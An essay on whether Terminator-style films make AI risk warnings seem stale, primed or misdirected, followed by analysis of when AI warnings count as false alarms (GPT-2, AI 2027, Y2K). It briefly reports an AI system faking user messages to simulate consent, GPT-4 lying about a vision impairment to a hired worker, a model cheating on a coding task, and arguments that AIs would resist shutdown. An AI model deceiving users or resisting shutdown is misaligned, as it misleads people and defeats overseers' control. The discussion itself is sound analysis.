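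In *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet "becomes self aware at 2:14 AM" on 29 August 1997. But a program can be misaligned, pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend, whether or not it has any experiences. Viewers who have learned to watch for an awakening may see nothing alarming in a model that cheats on a programming task, and those who think machines can never be conscious may conclude that machines can't be dangerous either.

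The machines' hostility in some rogue-AI films is closer to researchers' warnings than critics of the films usually admit. Researchers argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the plots of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* resemble that argument. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, quotes dialogue showing that *Terminator*'s Skynet doesn't hate anyone. It attacks because its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it sees people as a threat. In *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction shows robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity", which audiences find ridiculous.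 Her description is closer to *The Matrix*, whose machine villain calls humanity a plague.

The robot body is the most memorable part of the Terminator story but the least relevant, because Skynet itself is software and most real evidence of misalignment also concerns software. Steven Greenhut's R Street Institute column *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (September 2026) mentions one such case, in which an AI system inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, then told the user that the messages were the user's own.

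Researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would begin with a sudden revolt. Skynet decides humanity's fate "in a microsecond", and Yudkowsky and Bostrom have described something similar, in which a single system quickly becomes able to overpower everyone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a catastrophe in which people come to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, including control of the military, and society breaks down when those systems fail. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group, had counted 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 by the time Greenhut wrote in September. Because little goes wrong in the films before the revolt, someone who expects a catastrophe like theirs could easily regard all of these incidents as minor faults.

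The films also make the danger look more manageable than many researchers think it is. Humans fight the machines on fairly equal terms, presumably because the plot requires them to have a chance. As skluug puts it, anyone who expects AI to become far more intelligent than people should call the real risk "worse than Terminator".

### Three hypotheses

Each of the reader's possible reactions corresponds to a hypothesis about how the story affects people.

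| Hypothesis | Supposed effect of the story | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Evidence that resembles a film seems stale or silly | A picture of Skynet weakens a warning, especially for people who have seen many such films |
| Priming | The film makes the danger easier to imagine and so more believable | A picture of Skynet strengthens a warning |
| Misdirection | People pay attention to the wrong features | People stay worried, but about consciousness or robots, and favour measures that would not prevent the actual problem |

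Piper's complaint applies even to someone seeing the story for the first time, because a plot about a time-travelling assassin is silly without repetition. The complaint is nonetheless often taken as a case of saturation. The difference matters to campaigners because they can explain that nobody expects time travel, but they cannot undo an audience's familiarity with a story.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a simple explanation for priming in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* (2023). People judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. History contains few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so both experts and citizens turn to vivid fiction. Drezner was answering a cryptographer who had divided the AI safety community into people with addressable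 concerns and people who "saw Terminator too many times". Drezner expects familiar stories to help people imagine the danger, but the cryptographer used one to mock it.

Misdirected public attention could influence policy even if experts agree it is a mistake. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that whether people perceive AI as conscious will be central to decisions about regulating it, whatever scientists conclude. Voters might then demand protection from machines that seem to have feelings and ignore those that don't, such as automated trading programs.

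The hypotheses can all be true of different people. A film might make the danger vivid to a teenager and embarrassing to an engineer.

### People who watch robot films

If saturation is real, people who have seen many robot films should be harder to alarm. Two surveys found something like this. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Half of the films portrayed robots in a broadly negative way. People who had seen more of them had less negative attitudes towards robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only three films had a significant effect individually, and all three portrayed robots sympathetically.

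Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot. Those who recalled more films felt less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the researchers were surprised that this seemed to hold even for threatening robots such as the Terminator.

Neither survey supports much of a conclusion about AI warnings. People who like technology probably watch more films about it, and nearly half of Riek and colleagues' participants were visitors to a London event built around *Blade Runner*. Sundar and colleagues studied whether older people would accept a robot that fetches water or reminds them to take their pills. Someone can be comfortable with such a robot and still take a report of a deceptive AI system seriously. *Optimus Primed* (2020), which partly repeated Sundar and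 colleagues' study, found that the robot characters people recalled had little to do with their ideas of what robots are.

In a larger survey about AI itself, the University of Delaware found in March 2020 that 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. But *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same survey and found no significant relationship between science-fiction viewing and support for AI once it allowed for education, income, technology news and other factors.

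They also reinterviewed 1,205 of the original 1,936 people about six months later. Science-fiction viewing alone did not predict a change in support, but it did in combination with other habits. The table shows predicted support in the second survey on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Rarely or never watches science fiction | Regularly watches science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
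| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI in 2020, may have led science-fiction fans to see the menacing films as exaggerated. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because frightening plots are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are guesses, and the combinations of habits explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support. If the first guess is right, the news people read partly determines whether a film dulls or sharpens their concern, and much of the AI news in 2026 has been less favourable.

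When the first survey asked what AI made people think of, only 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named the Terminator or Skynet. Robots were far more common, with 554 mentions. This gives some support to the idea of misdirection, although people who answered "robots" may simply have been naming a familiar kind of machine.

### Experiments with frightening images and labels

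Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment within the March 2020 survey. They chose at random who saw a reminder of a film, so a prior liking for technology cannot explain the result. Participants read a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. They also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a robot from the Marvel films), or no pictures. They then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

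The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest among people who saw the film villains next to the warning, averaging 2.22 on the scale from 0 to 4. People who read only the warning averaged 2.41 across all the pictures. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the sentence about benefits with pictures of Alexa and Siri.

Skynet and the warning seem to have reinforced each other, as priming predicts, whereas saturation predicts that Skynet would make the warning easier to dismiss. The effect was small, and the average for each combination is imprecise because each had about 120 people. Participants also saw a general warning rather than evidence about a particular system, and they saw it more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Still, this is the most direct comparison of a warning with and without the film,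 and it doesn't support the view that a warning fails if it resembles the film.

The debate over autonomous weapons is another test of the trope, because campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots" and opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the label did not change public support for a ban campaign, though it seemed to affect media coverage. If so, the trope may do more to get an issue into the news than to change public opinion.

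Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter then asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films fresh in their minds. The two political scientists reported in Good Authority in 2018 that neither the reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first.

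These people had seen the story many times, so saturation should have affected them most, but a reminder of it made them more worried. This subgroup result could be due to chance and needs to be replicated. Most participants who explained their opposition gave moral or tactical reasons and did not mention films.

### Human words for machines

Journalists and researchers write that a model "thinks", "decides" or "wants" something. Critics worry that this *anthropomorphic language*, which describes a machine as if it were a person, misdirects readers in a subtler way, by leading them to imagine a mind like Skynet's.

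Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers edited the texts into two versions. Participants read in one version that nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

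The two versions had much the same effect. Hou and colleagues compared whether the data better fitted a meaningful difference between the wordings or little to none. With both technologies combined, the data favoured little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which concerned whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive. A separate group that read explicit warnings about AI changed some of its views, so the survey could detect a shift.

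The experiment makes it unlikely that a few human verbs in one article will mislead readers much, but it doesn't rule out that films do. Participants had presumably spent years absorbing stories about thinking machines before reading either version, and Hou and colleagues did not ask them whether AI is conscious. Hou and colleagues also point out that repeated exposure could have an effect that a single session misses.

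### What people say when they reject the danger

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) analyses the reasons given by 342 Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, out of 1,101 who were shown it.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
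| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not sentient, intelligent or independent enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people brought up science fiction. One thought people who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Another participant recalled writing a 1984 paper about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that 39 years had passed. That remark is closer to the cry wolf effect than to saturation.

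More people seem to have been misdirected. Those who thought AI harmless because it has no feelings or consciousness had accepted the film's idea that a machine needs these to be dangerous, then noticed that real machines lack them. So misdirection can also lead people to dismiss the risk, and a campaigner might wrongly blame saturation for this.

These figures probably understate the influence of films, because people don't always know why they believe something, and people who ignore the subject have no reasons to give. The participants were also responding to a general statement in 2023, not to evidence of misalignment. But if saturation were a common reason for rejecting AI warnings, more than 3% of sceptics would probably have mentioned it.

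People who know the films can still respond to an argument that is new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge of AI risk raised their estimate of the danger, and none lowered it. Most had presumably heard of *The Terminator*. But they had chosen to attend, so the general public may be harder to persuade, and there were only 89 respondents in all.

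In his column, Greenhut writes that the British incident report "reads like a scene from 'Terminator'" and tells readers to relax. His reasons have little to do with the film, so the column is not a clear example of saturation. He thinks that every technology has good and bad aspects, and that regulators who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles have no hope of controlling AI. He also found his own conversations with an AI agent "downright creepy".

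### How to measure saturation

No study appears to have directly measured trope saturation. The film surveys measured attitudes to robots or to AI in general, and the experiments used warnings, labels or neutral descriptions. To test trope saturation, researchers would need to show people the same real evidence with and without its resemblance to rogue-AI stories.

Researchers could start with a real incident, such as the fake user messages. Half the participants would read about it under a headline mentioning Skynet, like those of July 2026, with a picture of a Terminator. The other half would read the same facts presented as a software failure. For two weeks beforehand, half of each group would watch rogue-AI films while the rest watched films about space travel. The researchers would measure attention, belief, concern and action separately, for example by recording how long people read,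 whether they think the incident could happen again, how worried they are, and whether they sign up for more information.

If familiar stories cause saturation, the extra films should weaken the response to the Skynet version more than the response to the plain one, but if they cause priming, the films should strengthen the response to the Skynet version. To detect misdirection, the researchers could ask readers what would have prevented the incident and check whether those who read the Skynet version were more likely to choose a ban on armed robots.

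The study would have to be large. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read the warning differed from people who read about benefits by 0.17 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size between films and headlines, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the four groups. Even then, two weeks of films would add little to what most adults have already seen. Comparing countries could help, because evil robots are less dominant in Japanese fiction than in Western fiction, but Japan differs from Western countries in many other ways.

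### The argument over Terminator comparisons

Advocates have had to choose a strategy without such a study, and many of the best-known have rejected the comparison. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious robots "a cartoon fear". Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article with a Terminator. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in an article that an AI disaster won't look like the film.

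skluug argues that telling people AI risk is not like *Terminator* is both false and counterproductive. The film is plausible because we may build machines more powerful than ourselves and those machines may not share our goals, and people worry about AI for the same two reasons. An advocate who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. A contributor to the online discussion *Sci-Fi Author* would go further and tell the public, "Yes, Skynet is actually happening, please help us stop this."

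The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example of fiction helping a cause. He credits the comet that struck Jupiter in the 1990s, together with the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* that followed, with helping to win lasting support from both US parties for work on asteroids. But the public had seen a real impact before it saw the films, and astronomers could explain exactly what they would do with funding. The example is therefore better evidence for pairing a film with a real event than for relying on a film alone.

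The charge of falsehood goes too far. Whether AI risk is "like" *The Terminator* depends on which features one compares, and an advocate who denies the resemblance may sincerely be thinking of the robots. But the usual claim that Skynet acts out of hatred is wrong, and a listener who knows the film may notice. The disagreement is partly about audiences. An official with ten minutes may stop listening at the word "Skynet", while someone new to the subject may need a picture to understand why it matters. Bingaman and colleagues' results weakly favour skluug's side for the general public, but nobody has run the same experiment on officials or engineers.

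### Why fiction is not evidence

A film can help someone understand a possibility, but it can't make it more likely. Ed Finn, whom Young and Carpenter were answering, warned that thinking about AI through killer-robot stories is dangerous because stories influence how people decide such systems should operate. Even skluug comes close to treating the films as evidence by saying that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, but screenwriters also choose plots because they are exciting. A sceptic likewise gains nothing by pointing out that a danger appears in films, since pandemics do too.

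Familiar plots can also distort evidence as people retell it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari often tells, in which the model GPT-4 hired a human online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. Harari's version closely followed OpenAI's published version, which left these details out. The model did invent the excuse, but what happened was less dramatic than the popular version. Anyone who learns the details later has a reason to doubt the next such story. Quanta also had to publish a correction about how the humans had intervened.

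The essay argues that people are more afraid of a machine that wants something than of one that knows a lot, and that they see wants where there are none because chatbots use language so well. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that nobody imagines a video generator plotting to avoid being switched off. She cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks people model the single-minded AI on the corporation, which pursues profit above all else.

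Mitchell and Geoffrey Hinton disagree about whether real systems would try to survive. Hinton accepts the argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to survive. Mitchell replies that intelligence doesn't work that way, since a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which must constantly maintain itself or fall apart. But Hinton's argument doesn't require the machine to care, because a program could resist being switched off in order to finish its task.

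From these interviews, Quanta concludes that today's systems show no evidence of goals of their own and that there is no reason to fear they will develop a will to live. The incidents that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted in 2026 don't prove otherwise, since an AI system can fake a user's consent without wanting to survive. But the incidents do show that AI systems can cause problems without a will to live. Mitchell similarly says in the essay that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

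## When an AI warning counts as a false alarm

A tornado warning covers a specific area and usually expires within an hour, so the weather service soon knows whether to count it as a false alarm. Most AI warnings have no expiry date. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) lists years of warnings about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." Whether they were false alarms depends on what each warning predicted and by when.

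### Four kinds of warning

| Kind | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | AI will replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027 | The date passes and it hasn't happened |
| Probability over a period | There is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | No single outcome, unless the probability was close to 0% or 100% |
| Conditional warning | If a company builds superintelligence without better safeguards, everyone will die | A company does so and people survive |
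| Warning with no date | AI could one day escape human control | Only a flaw in the reasoning, or a lasting solution to the problem |

Dated predictions are the easiest to check. Jones recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to rid the world of spam within two years, and by 2006 anyone with an email account could see that he had been wrong. Dated predictions about AI can be harder to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Its author expected the forecast to be clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027, but warned that the public might find out late if companies kept their strongest systems to themselves. It was also unclear whether Anthropic thought AGI by early 2027 was more likely than not.

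A single probability estimate is hard to test. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 10% chance, about ten should happen, but nobody can repeat the test a hundred times for human extinction. Nobody would be left to record that an extinction warning had come true, either. Survivors will always find that every such warning so far has proved false, so they can't use the false alarm ratio to judge whether the next one deserves attention.

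The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning. Years without a catastrophe don't test that warning as long as nobody has built the superhuman AI it refers to. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk has neither a condition nor a date.

Speakers often mix these kinds of warning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential takeover by AIs within 6–12 months. The period is precise, but "potential" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a year without a takeover would count much less against a 5% prediction than against a 50% one.

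### What quiet years should change

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a warning is right and that there is no risk at all. After a quiet period, Bayes' rule gives the person's new confidence in the warning:

new confidence = (c × q) / (c × q + (1 − c))

Here c is the old confidence, 0.5 in this case, and q is the chance of a quiet period if the warning is right. If there is no risk, a quiet period is certain.

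A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. That is close to the estimate an Anthropic researcher gave in September 2026. Even if the warning is right, there is a 97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, so those three years should lower someone's confidence in the warning only from 50% to about 49% (0.485 / 0.985).

| Warning | Quiet period | Chance of quiet if the warning is right | Confidence falls from 50% to |
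|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 3 years | 97% | 49% |
| 10% within ten years | 10 years | 90% | 47% |
| 50% within three years | 3 years | 50% | 33% |
| 90% within three years | 3 years | 10% | 9% |

Somebody who dismisses a warning of a 10% chance of disaster because nothing has happened since 2023 is overreacting. But they would be right to become much more sceptical of someone who said in 2023 that disaster was 90% likely by 2026.

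Even ten quiet years would barely count against a 10% warning, but this also means that events are unlikely to expose a speaker who made the number up. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that the September estimate seems "plucked out of thin air" and that nobody asked how its author had arrived at it. This is a better objection than pointing out that no catastrophe has happened, because a warning that events can hardly test has to be judged by its reasons.

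### Risk that grows with capability

The even spread is unrealistic, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. Suppose the total risk is still 10% over ten years, but each year is twice as dangerous as the one before. The first three years then account for only 7/1,023 of the total risk, or about 0.07 percentage points, and the final year accounts for about half. After three years without a catastrophe, confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to 49.98%.

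A sceptic may reply that this makes the warning impossible to refute. After each year without a catastrophe, the speaker can say the real danger comes later, as preachers have done when their predicted date for the end of the world passed.

The reply has some merit, but assuming that risk grows over time only delays the test. The total risk over the ten years is still 10%, so ten years without a catastrophe should lower confidence to 47%, whether the risk was spread evenly or concentrated at the end. A speaker can avoid the test only by moving the deadline, which listeners can notice if the original period was clear.

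People can also check the growth assumption well before the decade ends. It implies that AI systems will keep becoming more capable and that failures to control them will become more serious as they do. If capabilities stalled, or if much stronger models misbehaved less often and less harmfully for several years, people would have reason to doubt the assumption. A speaker who says in advance which of these results would count against the warning is much less open to the sceptic's charge.

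### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. These are ordinary crimes and nuisances, far less serious than the harms meant by catastrophic AI risk.

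In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI described its release decision as an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model. The announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", which critics often attribute to OpenAI. EFF, a digital rights organisation, criticised the company the same month for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

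OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company used the time between releases to study the risks and benefits of each size. It learned that 72% of one group of readers judged news articles written by GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. It also learned that researchers could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

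Holding GPT-2 back may have prevented some misuse in 2019. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but none had publicly released a full-size copy. The delay can't explain why there was no flood of GPT-2 propaganda after November, when anyone could download the model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that the feared harms failed to appear partly because alternatives already existed. That might explain why the release itself changed little, but not why the alternatives didn't lead to widespread abuse either.

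"False alarm" is a mostly fair description of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself, though the company admitted it might be wrong, which made the warning fairly mild. The term is less fair for the broader warning that language models would make deception easier. In a later review of its models, OpenAI described real cases of misuse, some of which it had been slow to deal with.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus sees GPT-2 as the start of a routine of "Scare, hype, release." His latest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026 and released more widely, with added safeguards, about two months later. The two cases differ in their evidence. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a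 test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor.

Anthropic had also said in April that it would release models of this strength once it had developed safeguards, so the later release doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. The release would show this if the safeguards turned out to be useless and nobody did any damage with the models anyway.

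### The AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then improves itself into superintelligence, all within 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that the world might end that year.

The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 80% likely that the event will happen in another year or never. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, adds that they filled in many details they considered unlikely, because a scenario has to be specific. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AI ends up with.

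A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians for AGI that Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave over the years.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
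| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario appeared. In January 2026 The Guardian nevertheless reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers made the delay look longer than it was by comparing the group's old most likely year with its new central estimate. The group was partly to blame, because it had put the year in the title and, as it admitted, had not reported its old medians prominently.

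The delay was real, and the early results supported it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, they had expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model solved 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded their prediction.

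The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

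Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

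As of December 2026, it is too early to call *AI 2027* a false alarm, since the year in its title hasn't started. The forecasts still deserve some distrust, because the authors were badly surprised within three months and have no firm explanation for it. The new dates also rest heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain enough that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers have good reason to take the possibility of AGI in the next few years seriously, even though no particular date is very reliable.

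Unlike most AI warnings, this one can soon be tested. The middle of its range is a 50% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028. If that hasn't happened by then, someone who gave even odds to this forecast and a view that ruled out the event should lower their confidence in the forecast to 33%. However, the authors' prediction that AI will replace human researchers in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments did slow it that much, as the authors urge, a missed date would no longer count against the prediction.

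The forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from whether such a system would harm anyone. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align it, but they could be right about the date and wrong about alignment, or the reverse.

### Job losses

Jones's complaint about jobs shows how easily people drop the dates from warnings when they repeat them. He writes that "Tech Bros" predicted years ago that AI would take people's jobs, in a "blue-collar bloodbath". But the best-known warning of this kind, which Amodei gave in May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

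Jones cites no employment figures, but his "none of that has come to pass" is true of mass unemployment. Even so, it is too early in 2026 to call Amodei's warning a false alarm, because its five years run until May 2030. Critics could fairly say that the range is so wide that it's hard to know what to expect in any one year, and that because Amodei said "could", he wouldn't be wrong if nothing happened. A better warning would have said how likely the losses were and which occupations would be affected first.

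Predictions that AI will take "our jobs", with no date or number, are even harder to judge. The speaker can say the prediction was right because some people have already lost work to AI, and a critic can say it was wrong because most people still have jobs.

### Harm that precautions prevent

Warnings that people act on, like those about toxic pollution, can also look false afterwards, which is sometimes called the *preparedness paradox*. Suppose a warning gives a 50% chance of disaster within three years, and companies then adopt strong safeguards that cut the chance to 10%. Even if the warning was right, there is now a 90% chance that the three years pass without disaster. Someone who was 50% confident in the warning, and expected no disaster if it was wrong, should still be 47% confident after three quiet years, compared with 33% if there had been no safeguards. But it is hard to know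 whether the safeguards reduced the risk.

People still disagree about whether warnings of the year-2000 computer bug were a false alarm. To save storage, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail and that bank records would vanish. Organisations spent as much as US$500 billion worldwide checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing went wrong, and in a survey that year, 63% of computer professionals and consumers called the problem mostly hype.

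The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that prepared very little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and several countries in eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet none of these countries had serious failures, and most small businesses didn't either.

He also thinks people could have known this in advance. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to deal with dates in 2000. No critical failures occurred in 1999, so the best guess was that none would occur in 2000 either. The quiet year was informative here because Gartner had predicted what share of the failures would occur in it.

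The US President's Council on the problem defended the repairs by pointing to surveys in which more than 70% of companies had found year-2000 faults before the date, nearly all of them unknown to the public. It suggested that other countries had relied less on computers or had benefited from American work. Quiggin finds it absurd to say that Italy relied less on computers. He also doubts the explanation about American work because, according to the official account, each organisation had to check its own devices. If copying American solutions was enough, he argues, Australia could have done the same and saved much of its A$12 billion.

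Some of the people who did the repairs are sure they prevented harm. In a reply to *Y2K*, an essay Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected laboratories testing millions of patients in Queensland. An article in The Conversation likewise says that people who felt misled "couldn't have been more mistaken". Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. His complaint is about the microwave ovens and fax machines, and about the small firms that paid for help they didn't need.

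Important systems did contain faults, as the warnings said, and repairing them probably prevented some serious failures. But the warning that society would collapse was a false alarm, because countries that ignored it did not collapse. Almost nobody seriously studied the costs and benefits, so nobody knows how much of the money was well spent.

Quiggin also noticed that the officials in charge could claim to have been right whether or not systems failed, since any failures would justify their worry and they could credit their programme if nothing failed. An AI company that credits its safeguards for every year without an incident can do the same, unless somebody can compare it with a company that has no safeguards.

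Researchers can make such comparisons for smaller AI harms, for example by testing the same model with a safeguard switched on and off. For a catastrophe that would reach every country at once, they would have no comparison case like Italy. If AI never causes such a catastrophe, people may still argue decades later about whether the precautions prevented it.

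## Suspicion of the people who give the warnings

Many people regard warnings from AI companies much as a driver might regard a mechanic who tells her that her brakes are about to fail and offers to replace them for $900. He knows more about brakes than she does, and he may be right. But he earns money if she believes him, so she may doubt him even if he has never been wrong before.

### Competence and honesty

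*Source credibility* is how much an audience believes a speaker. It depends mainly on whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the truth (competence) and would tell it (honesty). *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), which studies how people judge text written by AI, credits Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss with laying the groundwork for research on source credibility in 1951. They gave students identical articles but attributed them to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. More students changed their minds when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared. The students seem to have remembered the arguments after they stopped connecting them with the source.

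Issuing many false alarms mostly damages a forecaster's reputation for competence. People can also come to doubt the honesty of a speaker who has something to sell, even if that speaker has not yet made a prediction that could prove wrong.

People who defend the AI warnings often stress the competence of those who give them. The British writer Andrew Doyle thinks audiences should not dismiss the warnings as "doom-mongering", because many of the people giving them, including Jacob Coxon, have helped build the most advanced systems. He admits that audiences jaded by climate alarm will be tempted to do so.

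People who can train a language model are not necessarily good at predicting human extinction. They know how models misbehave in tests, but the chance that a misbehaving model could overpower governments also depends on biology, computer security and politics. The computer scientist Cal Newport treats the leaders of AI companies as sincere believers in a kind of technological salvation, but he thinks they are wrong. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he considers their abilities too uneven and limited.

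### Criti-hype

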